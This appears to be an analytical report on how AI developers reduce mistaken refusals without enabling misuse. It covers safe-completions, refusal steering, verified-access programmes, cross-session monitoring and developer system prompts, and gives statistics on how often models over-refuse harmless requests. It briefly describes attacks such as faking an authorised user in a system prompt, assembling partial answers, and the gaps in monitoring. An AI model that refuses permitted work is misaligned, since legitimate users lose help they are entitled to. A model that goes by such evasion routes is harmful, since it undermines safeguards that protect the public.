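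Both scores run from 0 to 1. Detailed instructions for something dangerous get 0 for safety, so their reward is 0 however helpful they are. A bare refusal gets 1 for safety but close to 0 for helpfulness. A general answer might get 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6, which makes it the best choice when the full answer is unsafe. Pointing the user to a safe alternative also raises the helpfulness score.

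OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. Its models used to refuse anything that looked like a request for advice on committing a crime. Under the new policy, they should withhold only what would make the harmful act materially easier, so they may, for example, describe in broad terms how car thieves work. If the user states an intention to do harm, the models should refuse to give even a broad description.

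GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, declined to give the fireworks specifications. It referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template without numbers. A licensed pyrotechnician would get more from this than from a bare refusal, but less than from o3's answer to the politer request.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had another model grade the replies. The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe replies than the other to dual-use prompts and about as many to harmless and malicious ones. Its safe replies were also more helpful for all three kinds of prompt.

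The gain in helpfulness was largest on malicious prompts, at more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, partly because a bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and a reply with concrete alternatives scores up to 3. The gain was small on harmless and dual-use prompts, which matter more for over-blocking. Human reviewers preferred the new training more clearly. They compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy, and found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other reply more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies and 87% of the other replies safe.

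In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion version did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illicit activity. The researchers think the additional failures were probably less severe, because models trained this way generally gave less usable detail in their unsafe replies. On a set of 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, but the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

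The prompts came from ordinary users, so the results show little about an attacker who collects partial answers and assembles them. The results may also make the method look better than it is if a researcher counts only refusals, because some people who used to get a refusal now get an incomplete answer. GPT-5's answer at least made clear to the fireworks user what it left out, so that user could look elsewhere, unlike the lawyer who receives a translation that was softened without notice.

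### Training on near neighbours and steering refusals

If a model refuses harmless requests because they share wording with the harmful ones in its training data, developers can train it to answer those harmless requests. Xue and colleagues did this with the 248 rewrites they had made by removing the harmful intent from harmful requests. For comparison, they trained the same models with about 22,000 general instructions as the harmless examples. The figures below are averages over five sets of harmless requests and three sets of harmful ones.

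| Model and harmless training examples | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before refusal training | 6.5% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3, 22,000 general instructions | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3, 248 near neighbours | 28.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5, before refusal training | 3.9% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 22,000 general instructions | 67.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 248 near neighbours | 28.5% | 3.2% |

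The choice of examples mattered far more than their number. But the models became about ten times as likely to answer a harmful request. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the two kinds of example being similar while pulling the model in opposite directions. Four extra points may be acceptable for a model that might otherwise help with petty fraud, and far too many for one that can help make a pathogen.

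The two models also still refused 59% and 52% of harmless requests on the hard part of OR-Bench, where the wording was most misleading. These figures are a poor guide to commercial systems because both models are small, their refusals had previously been removed, and the researchers scored replies by searching for stock refusal phrases. The method can also pass on another model's mistakes. Xue and colleagues kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it, so the training set would exclude any kind of harmless request that GPT-4o always refuses.

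A developer can also adjust refusals without retraining, by steering the model's internal activity as it runs:

a′ = a + c · v

Here a is the list of activations at one layer and v is a direction associated with refusing. Researchers can find v by comparing the model's average activations on requests it refuses and requests it answers. The number c sets the strength, and refusals become more likely when it is positive and less likely when it is negative.

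Using the same c for every request has much the same drawback as moving a classifier's threshold, because it also changes how the model responds to harmful requests. A method has to act selectively to reduce both errors. ReFuse, the defence for diffusion language models, came close on LLaDA. It stopped most attacks but added a few refusals of harmless requests.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more modest use of steering, which guides the reply towards an explanation and constructive alternatives without moving the boundary between refusing and answering. This could make a mistaken refusal more useful to the user, but it isn't meant to make such refusals rarer.

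### Looser limits for verified users

A penetration tester needs the details that a safe-completion leaves out. Better classifiers won't allow this work for everyone on Fable, because Anthropic blocks it on purpose. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers can disguise a dangerous biology task as ordinary research, and proposes checking who scientists are before giving them access.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two programmes that give qualified people access to Claude Mythos, which has looser limits. The Cyber Verification Program is for security teams doing defensive work. The Life Sciences Verification Program is for research and development professionals, and loosens only the limits on biology. Anthropic developed it with the US government and initially gave Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites applications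 through both programmes and also offers security teams fuller use of Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

Verified users gain more from Mythos over Opus in some fields than in others. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on cybersecurity scenarios, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. On designing proteins that bind to a target, the two models scored 85.1% and 82.6%. For that task, a verified biologist would lose little by getting Opus with looser limits instead of Mythos. An unverified biologist has to use Opus with its safeguards on.

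OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that in April OpenAI added higher tiers for people who gave stronger proof that they were defenders. They could apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to accept more security work, such as analysing compiled programs without the source code. OpenAI now offers such access under the name Daybreak. It considers an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and does not accept everyone. Individuals must be at least 18.

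OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is narrower. It is for selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, which also considers their biosafety and security controls. The company acknowledges there that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

These rules favour people with institutional backing. An independent researcher, a small laboratory abroad or a student learning to defend a network may have an equally good reason to ask but much less proof of it. Verification also does little for people who come across a restricted subject by accident. A programmer whose folder contains one security report won't apply to a vetting programme to get it summarised.

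A verified account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account protection. It gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to do so. Members need a physical security key, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that applicants go through a government ID check, and that members who don't meet the sign-in requirement return to the ordinary limits.

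A key doesn't help if malware is already running on the member's computer, or if the member is the one misusing the account. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes an approach for AI tools in biology based on the rules against money laundering, under which banks check who a customer is and then keep watching the account. An identity check alone can't detect someone who gradually turns to misuse, but it's still needed alongside monitoring to establish who is responsible.

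### Judging patterns instead of single messages

A provider that can recognise misuse across many messages can block fewer doubtful ones. Suppose a sensitive detector flags 5% of an honest user's messages and 30% of an attacker's, with each message flagged independently. Blocking every flagged message would often interrupt honest users and still let through 70% of the attacker's messages. If the provider instead answers flagged messages and reviews any account with at least 15 flags in 100 messages, it will review over 99.9% of such attackers and about one in 7,400 honest accounts.

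In practice, however, false alarms cluster by subject. A security researcher might trigger 30 flags in 100 messages just by doing her job, so the review would pick out the same people a strict filter blocks. The provider needs to know something about her to interpret the pattern. Review also happens only after an attacker has received dozens of answers. That delay may be acceptable for spam, but a provider would still want to stop even a single request for help with a nerve agent.

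Monitoring of this kind requires the provider to keep conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and immediately discarding it is not enough. The company has also seen attackers use credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without a record of normal behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute ran its automated attack using accounts exempt from bans, and notes that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned.

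Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with the release of Fable 5 in June 2026. It already kept conversations from its consumer plans, so the new rule affected organisations with "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider analyses prompts and replies and then discards them. Many objected, especially in regulated industries, where strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents or reports on the safety of a drug. Anthropic promised not to train on such data, but customers would still have to let another company hold it, and stored conversations can leak.

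In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in response. The customer keeps the records in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer. The customer's staff review the flags, so no one at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

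This meets much of the privacy objection. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and move the data. The customer also has to staff the queue of alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. The arrangement suits a bank dealing with a stolen login or a rogue employee. It looks weaker against an organisation that is itself misusing the model, because its own staff receive the flags. Attacks spread over several customers may also be harder to connect when each customer holds its own records.

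Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. It let eligible customers use Fable without data retention until the system was ready. In the meantime, those customers have privacy but lack the checks across sessions that Anthropic considers necessary. Mythos 5.2 requires 30-day retention by default, though some customers in the cyber programme can keep their existing zero-retention agreements.

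OpenAI faced the same conflict. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that in August OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which is meant to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and replies. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had considered placing extra restrictions on what its cyber model would do for customers without data retention, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

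It is unclear whether monitoring has reduced blocking. Anthropic presents retention as a way to catch misuse and attributes the fall in Fable 5.1's false positives to more precise classifiers and a change in what it permits.

### Limits that developers set

The developer of an app for nurses knows more about its users than the model's provider does. The simplest way to give the model this information is through the system prompt. The gap between Fable 5's refusal rates with and without Claude.ai's safety instructions suggests that a system prompt can have a large effect. Developers can also use it to make a model stricter, for instance in a homework helper for children.

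But a model can't check a developer's description of its users any more than it can check a user's claim to have permission. Anyone who can open a developer account can invent an authorised user in the system prompt, as FAR.AI did in one of its attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An honest developer's settings can also reach the wrong people, because a member of the public who downloads an app for nurses gets the limits set for nurses.

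Providers therefore set some rules that developers cannot change. Anthropic's universal standards apply to every user and product. It adds requirements for uses with a higher risk of harm to individuals, and guidelines for consumer chatbots, products for minors and agents. These rules depend on enforcement, because a dishonest developer can ignore them until the provider notices.

A contract can hold a known customer to agreed terms. The policy text reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) lets Anthropic adapt its restrictions to the public mission and legal powers of certain government customers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. This avoids giving every developer the same freedom, but people affected by the government's use of the model must rely on Anthropic's judgement.

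### Who bears the remaining cost

All five methods leave some legitimate users worse off than they would be with no limits, or leave some risk of misuse. They differ in who is affected.

| Method | Remaining cost to users and developers | Remaining cost to the provider and the public |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-completions | Users with a good reason don't get the withheld details | The public bears the risk that attackers combine partial answers |
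| Near-neighbour training and steering | Users still get some mistaken refusals | The provider pays for training, and the public bears the risk of more harmful answers |
| Verified access | Applicants give up time and personal data, and people who can't qualify stay blocked | The provider pays for vetting, and the public bears the risk from a stolen or misused account |
| Monitoring across requests | Users lose privacy, or a business customer pays for storage and review | The provider runs the detection, and the public bears the harm done before it works |
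| Developer settings | Developers take on responsibility for the setting, and their users live with their mistakes | The provider has to police developers, and the public bears the risk from dishonest ones |

The provider chooses among these methods, but its own losses are mostly financial. A large bank that dislikes the result can negotiate, as the banks did over data retention. A student rejected by a verification programme lacks that leverage and can only use a weaker model or switch providers.
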